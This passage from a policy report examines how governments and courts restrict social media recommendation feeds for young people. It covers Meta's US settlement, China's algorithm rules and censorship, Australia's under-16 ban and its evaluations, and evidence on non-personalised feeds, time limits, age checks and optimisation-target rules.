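New Mexico won nearly $1 billion from Meta and also asked for changes to the company's recommendation algorithm, but Judge Biedscheid did not order them. According to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), he found that such an order could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta said it would appeal.

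Meta also tried to use Section 230 to stop a federal trial in Oakland, California, in a case that state attorneys general brought in 2023. The appeals court refused to hear the appeal at that stage, because Section 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). A company that can't stop a case early has to hand over internal documents and let its executives testify.

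Meta's trial in Oakland began on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement with more than 50 attorneys general from states and territories. Under the settlement, teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, also lists an independent auditor and a ban on showing teenagers how many likes a post has.

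The main change to ranking is an optional feed that isn't personalised, which teenagers can choose and parents can require. They can also turn off autoplay. Like the non-profiled feed that the EU's Digital Services Act requires, the feed helps only families who use it. Kopp (2026), in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*, objects that Meta still earns nearly all its money from advertising, which gives it a reason to capture and hold young people's attention.

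Meta (2026) puts the total payment at about $18 billion over ten years, but it will pay $5.3 billion of that only if YouTube and TikTok make matching payments and adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks. If they do, Meta's own limit will fall to one hour per app. These terms give the states a reason to pursue the other two companies. They also protect Meta from losing teenagers to an app with looser rules, which is a problem with regulating one company at a time.

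Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and New Mexico and Florida did not join the agreement (ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026)). The court has since entered the settlement as a binding judgment, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

Not every plaintiff has succeeded. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts. The harm to a school is less direct than the harm to a child who used the app.

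### China's rules for algorithms

China's government faces no comparable constitutional obstacle. Its Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and three other agencies issued, took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover shopping and delivery apps as well as video feeds. These articles matter most for ranking:

| Article | What it asks of companies |
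|---|---|
| 6 | Promote "mainstream values" and "positive energy", and curb the spread of harmful information |
| 8 | Don't build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending |
| 10 | Don't record illegal or harmful keywords as a user's interests |
| 11 | Show content that fits mainstream values in prominent places, such as the opening screen and trending lists |
| 12 | Remove duplicates and break up runs of similar content (encouraged) |
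| 17 | Let users switch personalised recommendations off, and choose or delete the interest tags attached to them |
| 24 | File the algorithm with the regulator, if it can influence public opinion or mobilise people |

Several of these rules would suit a European regulator. Under Article 10, a company could not list self-harm among the interests of a viewer who lingers on self-harm videos. Article 12 deals with repetition, the subject of the European Commission's case against TikTok. Adults as well as children can use the off switch.

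In China, a company has to file its algorithm with the regulator within ten working days of launching a service, and must include its own assessment of the algorithm. The regulator published its first list of 30 algorithms in August 2022, including those of Douyin and Kuaishou. The public part of a filing only briefly describes the algorithm's purpose and method, so outsiders can't use it to check how a feed ranks videos.

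The fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). The regulator's other powers, which include suspending updates to a service, are a much bigger threat to companies. In 2018, before these rules existed, the authorities made ByteDance permanently close a popular joke-sharing app that they considered vulgar. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised for a product out of step with "socialist core values" and promised to hire thousands more content reviewers.

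China's ban on addictive models sets no threshold for addiction, so a company can claim to obey it while working to keep people watching a little longer. The ban has not stopped companies from pursuing watch time. In papers from early 2026, Kuaishou's engineers were still judging new models mainly by time in the app and user retention.

Chinese regulators set detailed requirements through campaigns. In one, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025, they told platforms to stop pushing highly similar content and creating "information cocoons", a Chinese term close to "filter bubbles". Soon afterwards, Douyin launched its website explaining how it ranks videos. The site gives users more detail than most Western platforms do, but not enough for outsiders to calculate a video's score or learn how much Douyin promotes a video for its "positive energy".

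### What else China's rules suppress

The system that restricts violent and self-harm content also restricts political content. China's 2020 content rules prohibit terrorism, incitement to ethnic hatred, and material that harms the "honour and interests" of the nation or denigrates its official heroes. They encourage companies to promote Xi Jinping's political philosophy. They also tell platforms to resist other undesirable content, including sensational headlines, celebrity gossip and sexual innuendo.

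Censors have applied these powers to ordinary complaints about life. In 2023, the New York Times described a deleted video in which a retired woman showed what groceries she could buy with her entire monthly pension of 100 yuan (about $14). Platforms also deleted footage of the protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022. A two-month campaign that began in September 2025 targeted posts that stir up hostility between groups, promote violence or express excessive pessimism, including the idea that hard work is pointless.

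The European Commission also worries about feeds full of sadness, but it wants TikTok to stop sending such videos to teenagers who have asked it to stop. The Chinese campaign removed despairing posts for everybody, whether or not they were true. Seeing fewer hopeless videos may help a young man who can't find work, but he also loses a way of learning that many others are in the same position.

Promotion of official content is harder to measure than deletion. Yingdan Lu and Jennifer Pan, in *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos* (2022), found that government-affiliated accounts produced a large share of Douyin's trending videos. Most of these videos were not about politics, and they used bright images and very short lengths to attract attention. This suggests that officials compete for engagement as well as relying on favourable treatment. The study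 covered the trending page rather than the personalised feed, so it doesn't measure how much Douyin's ranking favours official accounts in that feed.

Douyin is stricter for children. In 2021, it put all users whose verified age was under 14 into a youth mode with a limit of 40 minutes a day and no access between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The youth mode feed features science experiments, museum exhibitions and history. The company decides what is good for the viewer, and many Western parents might like the result. China's example shows that a state with enough power over companies can get value judgments into ranking. It also shows how easily "harmful" can come to include whatever embarrasses the government when nobody independent can challenge the definition.

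### Australia's minimum age

Australia's parliament set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024. The rule took effect on 10 December 2025, and parents can't consent to an exception. *AB 1709* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that used Australia as a precedent, lists Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X, YouTube and Reddit among the platforms covered.

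Australian law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can demand information from a platform and ask a court to fine it up to A$49.5 million. Under her guidance, asking for a date of birth isn't enough. Platforms can estimate age from a selfie or from how an account is used, and they may ask for official documents only if they also offer another method. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that the law led to the closure of 4.7 million accounts.

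The law has no rules on what a feed shows or how it ranks videos, so a 16-year-old can receive the same engagement-driven feed as before. A 13-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in. The system then has no long viewing history to exploit, but the child also lacks the protections of a teenager's account. Lawmakers did not have to define harmful content or acceptable ranking, which is difficult, but the law also excludes children from harmless videos.

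In November 2024, before parliament passed the age limit, the government also promised a digital duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm on their services. An independent review of the country's online safety law, published in early 2025, recommended such a duty, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover or A$50 million, whichever is greater. Unlike the age limit, the duty could cover how platforms rank content and protect adults, much as the Digital Services Act does. It would also lead to the same dispute as that act over how much risk a company must remove.

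Other governments have adopted or proposed age limits of their own, besides the British ban and the EU proposal described earlier:

- **Denmark:** the government and several other parties agreed in November 2025 on a minimum age of 15, with parents able to allow younger teenagers.
- **Malaysia:** the government announced in November 2025 that it would bar under-16s from having accounts, starting in 2026.
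- **France:** the National Assembly voted for a minimum age of 15 in January 2026.
- **Spain:** the prime minister announced a plan for a minimum age of 16 in February 2026.
- **Brazil:** since March 2026, platforms have had to link under-16s' accounts to a parent's or guardian's.
- **Indonesia:** in March 2026, the government began requiring platforms it considers high-risk to close under-16s' accounts.

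## Which restrictions work, and what do they cost?

Governments, courts and companies have tried or proposed eight main kinds of restriction, including age limits on who may hold an account and demotion rules that reduce how far a video spreads. They have tested some of these on millions of people and others hardly at all.

| Option | What it acts on | Evidence | Main cost | Who decides what is bad |
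|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing defined content | Single videos | Reduces what it catches; misses repetition | Mistaken removal of lawful videos | Lawmakers, courts, platforms |
| Demotion, or no recommendation | A video's reach | Modest benefits in trials | Suppression that creators can't see | Mostly platforms |
| Feeds without profiling | Use of personal data | 27% fewer toxic posts seen in a large trial | Less relevant feeds, 35% less time in the app | Nobody judges videos |
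| Limits on autoplay, scrolling and time | The length of a visit | Prompts did little or backfired; firm limits barely tested | Interrupts harmless viewing too | Lawmakers or parents judge how much is too much |
| Age limits | Account holders | Fewer accounts, little change in use | Privacy, lost contact and hobbies | Lawmakers judge who is too young |
| Audits and data access | What outsiders know | No measured effect on feeds | Expense, sensitive viewing records | Regulators and auditors |
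| Liability for design | Companies' costs | Big settlements, effects not yet measured | Excessive caution | Judges and juries |
| Rules on the optimisation target | What ranking rewards | Company trials only | Hard to verify | Viewers, if their stated wishes count |

### Removing and demoting videos

Removal suits videos that are dangerous even if someone sees only one, such as instructions for self-harm. It doesn't stop someone from being shown a long run of dieting clips that the rules permit. Platforms can demote borderline videos, and the trials on X described earlier suggest that demotion can slightly reduce hostility between political opponents.

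Better evidence is hard to get, partly because platforms avoid removing posts as an experiment. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) explains that platforms fear being accused of political bias or of suppressing free speech.

Both methods require somebody to define what is harmful, and governments can abuse that power, as China did in its campaign against pessimistic posts. Kalra warns that India's 2021 rules for online platforms have done little to curb harmful recommendations but could help officials stifle dissent. Published definitions, independent regulators and appeals to a court reduce this danger. They work best for narrow categories such as incitement to violence, because a broad category such as "divisive content" gives officials much more discretion.

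Companies can abuse demotion too. In 2024, reporters saw internal TikTok documents that American states had obtained for lawsuits. According to MPR News' *Inside the TikTok documents*, Kentucky's investigators wrote that the company had changed its algorithm to show people it considered unattractive less often. An affected creator would see only a low view count and might conclude that the video was dull. TikTok said the coverage relied on misleading quotations and outdated documents taken out of context.

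The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial solution by requiring platforms to give creators reasons when they demote a post for being illegal or breaking the platform's terms. But creators can't easily tell whether a post was penalised or ranked low because the platform predicted little interest in it, so a company could disguise a penalty as a low prediction.

Filters can also block videos by people who are trying to help each other. Suppose 1,000 videos discuss self-harm: 100 encourage it and 900 describe recovery or offer support. A filter that catches 85% of the harmful videos and wrongly flags 10% of the others would block 85 harmful videos and 90 supportive ones. Human reviewers could correct many of these mistakes. A platform could also stop recommending flagged videos to strangers while leaving them available to followers, so existing support groups would keep their posts.

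### Switching personalisation off

The best-known early trial of an alternative feed gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that these users spent less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

That trial is now mainly of historical interest for short video. Kalra points out that a chronological feed still reflects the accounts people chose to follow. The participants also knew they were in a study. Kalra's experiment avoids both problems. It took place on "TipTop", her name for an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. Its posts include images and text as well as videos, and few users follow each other.

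From February to December 2023, TipTop stopped personalising the feeds of about 2 million randomly chosen users. It replaced each person's taste profile with a random one close to the average. Another 6 million users kept their normal feeds for comparison. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users of the Hindi version and used software to score the text in posts for toxicity, focusing on attacks on India's Muslim minority.

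Over a month, the average user without personalisation saw 27% fewer toxic posts. The change depended heavily on what people had been watching before.

| Toxic posts seen before the trial | Seen in a month with personalisation | Seen in a month without |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest | 10 | 13 |
| Average | 19 | 14 |
| Most | 38 | 19 |

Switching personalisation off therefore spreads exposure to extreme posts more evenly across users. That is worthwhile overall if harm comes mainly from seeing many such posts, but it leaves people who had avoided them worse off.

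Part of the average fall came from people using the app less. They viewed about 212 posts of all kinds in the month, compared with 247 for those with normal feeds. Toxic posts fell from about 7.7% of the posts they viewed to about 6.5%. By this measure, personalisation amplified toxic posts by a factor of only about 1.2 on average, and about 1.5 for the heaviest viewers of such posts.

People were also 18% more likely to share the toxic posts they did see, so the number shared fell by only 20%. Kalra concludes that existing tastes explain most of this behaviour. A survey found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and it was large enough to rule out a change of more than five percentage points.

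Time in the app fell by 35%, or about two and a half hours a month, which helps explain why companies don't make this change voluntarily. The people who had seen the most toxic posts cut their viewing sharply and reported spending more time on other platforms. A rule that covers only one app could therefore move part of the problem to other apps.

The TipTop trial is the most relevant large trial for laws that require or encourage feeds without profiling, but it can't show exactly what would happen on TikTok. TipTop's active users spent about seven hours a month in the app, mostly on greetings and religious posts, while the typical TikTok user spends about 48 hours. Creators also had no reason to adapt, because the change affected only 1% of users. If a whole country switched to feeds without profiling, creators might make fewer hostile posts for small, keen audiences and more posts designed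 to provoke everyone.

### Prompts, breaks and time limits

TikTok's best-known time limit barely reduced viewing. The limit is a prompt that appears after 60 minutes of use in a day. In the company's tests, average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, or 1.4%, according to documents that MPR News described. A project manager wrote that the real goal was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", not reducing time spent.

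A reminder can even increase viewing. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a large short-video platform that used clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. The platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform stopped promoting the clips.

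Luo and colleagues think the recommender had little evidence of whether some users liked celebrity clips, because it had rarely shown them any. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the system then recommended more clips of the same kind. Excluding reactions to safety messages from the training data might prevent this. The result may also depend on the celebrities, and a plain screen telling people to stop might not have had the same effect.

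Neither study tested a limit that users can't dismiss, such as the one in Douyin's youth mode or Meta's settlement with the American states. A firm limit should cut viewing more, at least in the app that imposes it, but it doesn't change the mix of videos. If a fifth of a girl's feed is dieting clips, a one-hour limit would reduce the number she sees from about 58 in 97 minutes to 36.

Time is a crude measure of risk. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, reviewed the clinical evidence and found that it doesn't support a simple screen-time explanation. Risk seems to depend more on how vulnerable a teenager is and whether the content is harmful. The strongest case for time limits is that they protect sleep and schoolwork whatever the feed contains, and that nobody has to judge videos to enforce them.

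Turning off autoplay and endless scrolling would make viewers decide more often whether to keep watching, but there is little direct evidence of how this would change what they see. If viewers had to tap for each new clip, the same ranking formula could still determine which clip they got.

### Australia's first year

Australia's age limit led platforms to close millions of accounts. Meta alone had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by the end of November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). But one child can hold several accounts, and most under-16s still use the platforms.

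The official evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the limit took effect and again about three months later.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had used any restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |

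Use of TikTok and YouTube didn't fall significantly, even though fewer children had accounts there. Some platforms work without logging in, and children can borrow a parent's or friend's account. The evaluation had no comparison group, so it may slightly understate the law's effect, since children tend to use more social media as they grow older.

Most children who kept an account didn't have to get around an age check. Half said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly. Another survey, reported by Reuters, found that only a third of under-16s had faced a selfie check, and that half of those checked had wrongly passed.

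Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over. If the law had sharply reduced use, there should have been a jump in use at age 16, but they found no clear sign of one. However, they designed the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which hints that the law had some effect.

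Later surveys are less encouraging. A July survey found that 105 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 had kept or created an account, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in 2024. A study led from the University of Chicago found that compliance among under-age users fell from about a quarter in the first months to 6% by mid-year, according to 柳's *社媒禁令1年了，澳大利亚孩子放下手机了吗？* (2026).

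The Chicago team had predicted a decline. In Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues' *Why Bans Fail* (2026), teenagers said they would leave only if about two-thirds of their peers left first. Only a quarter had gone, so most of those who quit could see their friends still posting. Teenagers also regarded those who obeyed the ban as less popular, so the most influential tended to stay.

Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, told Reuters that the law aims at a cultural change, which takes time. The official survey offers some support for this, as the share of children who said most people their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%. Enforcement has also tightened since researchers collected the data behind the 6% figure. Meta's total removals more than doubled between the end of June and the end of November. The results so far therefore show that an age limit does little when it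 is weakly enforced, but they can't show how much strong enforcement would change that.

These surveys also can't show whether the law reduced exposure to extreme content, because they covered accounts and use and did not record children's feeds. Most children in the official survey reported little or no change in their well-being, which isn't surprising because most of them were still using the platforms.

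### What young people lose, and where they go

An age limit blocks harmless uses as well as harmful ones. 柳 reports that Oscar, a 14-year-old in Sydney, made videos about catching and cooking fish until he lost his YouTube channel. His mother had supported the ban but began to have doubts. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that many adolescents consider social media critical to their social lives, while reviews have found only small links between its use and poor mental health. Social media could still seriously harm a few people even if the average link is small, but an age limit applies to everyone under 16.

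Some children may move to services with fewer safeguards. In eSafety's survey, use of Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8% and use of the photo-sharing app BeReal from 0.2% to 2.2%. Children also used messaging services and online games more often. Daily Excelsior's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban* mentions reports of a surge in downloads of smaller apps such as RedNote, Yope and Lemon8. Official figures don't show how many children moved to them.

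This movement was modest in the first three months, perhaps because so few children had to leave the big platforms. Stricter enforcement would probably increase it. Regulators can add new apps to the restrictions, but always with some delay. Adults may also lose track of what children do. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%.

Campaigners who want safer feeds often oppose these bans because they leave the platforms' design and business model unchanged. Dittmer argues that governments are choosing to regulate children instead of companies. A government could do both, but a ban gives platforms less reason to build a decent feed for 14-year-olds, because they officially have no users that age.

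### The privacy cost of age checks

A platform can't identify its 15-year-old users without also checking adults. Suppose software estimates ages from selfies with a typical error of two years (one standard deviation). If the pass mark is 16, about 31% of people who have just turned 15 will pass. Raising the pass mark to 18 cuts that to 7%, but about 16% of 20-year-olds will then fail and have to prove their age another way.

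Proving one's age often means handing over an identity document, which hackers may steal. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had used to settle disputes about age. People who watch videos about their sexuality, illness or politics have particular reason to avoid linking their names to what they watch.

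Better technology can reduce the loss of privacy by letting a separate service check a document and tell the platform only that the user is over 16. But *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) concludes that people can get round essentially all the methods it reviews, and that age checks make access harder but far from impossible. People commonly use a virtual private network, which makes a phone appear to be in another country. Checks tied to a Google or Apple account are harder to evade, because switching the account to another country takes more effort, but an adult can still help a child get past them.

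Checks can also teach children how the system works. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 15 Australians aged 12 to 16. The participants widely considered the ban unfair and ineffective, and encountering the checks helped them learn where it failed.

### Audits and lawsuits

People outside the company need audits and access to data to tell whether other restrictions work, though neither changes a feed directly. A single audit soon goes out of date, and Mosnar and colleagues argue that only repeated audits can establish whether a recommender's behaviour has changed. These audits can be intrusive, because a viewing history may reveal someone's depression or religion. Researchers can limit this risk by working on the platform's own secure computers and taking away only totals.

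Liability gives companies a financial reason to fix problems that no regulator has thought of. It also lets a court consider what happened to a particular person instead of judging a whole category of speech. But verdicts come years after the harm, and juries can disagree about the same design. If companies are liable for the harmful clips they recommend but not for the useful ones they suppress, they have a reason to suppress both. The large American verdicts and Meta's settlement date only from 2026, so there has been little time to measure whether they improved feeds.

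### Regulating what the system optimises

A rule on the optimisation target limits what a company's ranking may reward. For example, it could require the ranking to give a viewer's stated wishes more weight than her watch time. Such a rule is harder for a government to abuse than a list of forbidden subjects, because it applies equally to every political side and no official has to decide whether a sad song or an angry speech is harmful. It still involves a value judgment, that what people say they want should count for more than what they do, and it offers little protection to people whom other viewers enjoy seeing abused.

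It is hard to check that a company has complied. Suppose the law limits engagement to half of the ranking score, and a company gives equal weight to predicted engagement and predicted survey answers, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If engagement predictions vary from 0.1 to 0.9 between clips but nearly all the survey predictions lie between 0.48 and 0.52, engagement will still decide almost every comparison, so the company can obey the wording of the law and hardly change its rankings.

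An inspector with access to the system could detect this by removing one part of the score at a time and counting how many of the top videos change. Outsiders can't do that, because they see only the chosen videos, and many formulas could produce the same feed. A company can also change its formula the day after an inspection.

However, outsiders can test some of the results. Researchers could set up pairs of accounts, watch dieting clips for equally long on both, and then use one account in each pair to tell the app to stop showing them. If the app gives that request more weight than watch time, dieting clips should almost disappear from that account's feed and stay rare. A fall from 20% of the feed to 2% would mean about 6 such clips a day instead of 58, which researchers could detect with a modest number of accounts. A regulator could set how far an unwanted subject must fall and for how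 long, and leave the company to work out the formula.
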